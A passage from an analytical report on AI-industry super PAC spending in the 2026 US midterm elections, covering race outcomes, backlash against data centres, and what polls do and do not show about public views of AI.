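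| Florida, 25th district | $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (Democrat) | $857,000 for Scott Singer (Republican) | Moskowitz |
| Colorado, 8th district | – | $600,000 against Gabe Evans (Republican) | Manny Rutinel (Democrat) |
| Alabama, 2nd district | – | $960,000 for Rhett Marques (Republican), in the primary | Shomari Figures (Democrat) |
| Nebraska, Senate | – | $274,000 for Pete Ricketts (Republican) | Ricketts, against an independent |

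In each of these races with a Democratic candidate, the Democrat won, whichever AI network supported them. In Florida, the two networks opposed each other directly, and Leading the Future's candidate won although Public First had spent more than three times as much. The Democrats took control of Congress that night, so party explains these results better than AI policy does. Leading the Future's side may have done worse because it favored Republicans. Rouhandeh (2026), in *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*, counted $18.5 million from pro-AI groups for Republicans and $11 million for Democrats.

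Other wealthy donors did badly too. *‘This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics’* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Elon Musk's candidate lost in Texas and that the billionaires Vivek Ramaswamy and Rick Jackson lost their own races. The $74.7 million that cryptocurrency and AI groups spent on the losing side of close races is also weak evidence about AI, because cryptocurrency groups spent more than $64 million of it in a single Senate race in Ohio.

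South Carolina offers the best evidence of a backlash against AI money in particular. Andrews called her opponent "Data Center Darline" and set up a website under that name, and one advertisement said that data centres were "bankrolling her campaign". Andrews thus used the industry's largest spending on a close race against the candidate it supported. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) also reports that opposition to data centres played a part in several key races. But people dislike data centres for many reasons, and a voter who is angry about one may have no opinion about whether AI could escape human control.

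The super PACs may still describe the year as a success. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) explains how they could do so, using the example of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC whose method they copied. Fairshake's spokesman claimed wins in 86 of 93 races. By White's count, it won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Leading the Future also put most of its general-election money into safe seats. Altman, however, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

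### Did the spending change what people think?

The public was uneasy about AI near both the start and the end of the year's election spending. When Anthropic announced its first gift in February, it cited a poll in which 69% of Americans said the government was doing too little to regulate AI. In September, after most of the spending, a CNN poll reported by Rouhandeh found that more than 75% had fears and concerns about AI's growth. Seven in ten told Gallup that they opposed data centres in their area.

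The difference between 69 and 75 does not measure a change in opinion, because the first poll asked about regulation and the second about fear. A person can be afraid of AI and still distrust the government to regulate it. None of these polls asked how likely people thought a catastrophe was. Leading the Future started work in August 2025, so even the February poll was taken after the campaign had begun.

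Landymore (2026), in *AI Billionaires Are Flooding Money Into Politics to Influence Elections*, describes a survey of more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio by Guardrails Action, an advocacy group. Three-quarters said they would be less likely to vote for a candidate who had accepted a donation from an AI super PAC, and a quarter said they would switch parties for a candidate who took a strong stand against AI companies and data centres. The group belongs to an alliance that campaigns against AI money, so it has an interest in the result. The question about donations is also unrealistic, because super PACs can't legally donate to candidates. They buy their own advertisements, and many voters never learn who paid. People also tend to overestimate how readily they would change parties.

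Continued public worry doesn't prove that the campaigns failed. Suppose 75% of people are worried about AI now, but 85% would have been if nobody had paid influencers to talk about China. The influencers would then have had a large effect, even though a poll taken today would still show that most people are worried. The same poll result could also follow a campaign that made people more suspicious. The election ads probably didn't change beliefs about AI risk in either direction, since so many of them never mentioned AI.

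An experiment would give a better answer. Researchers could show Build American AI's videos to half of a random sample of voters, ControlAI's to some of the others, and nothing to the rest, then ask everyone how dangerous AI is and what the government should do about it. Asking again a month later would show whether any effect lasted.
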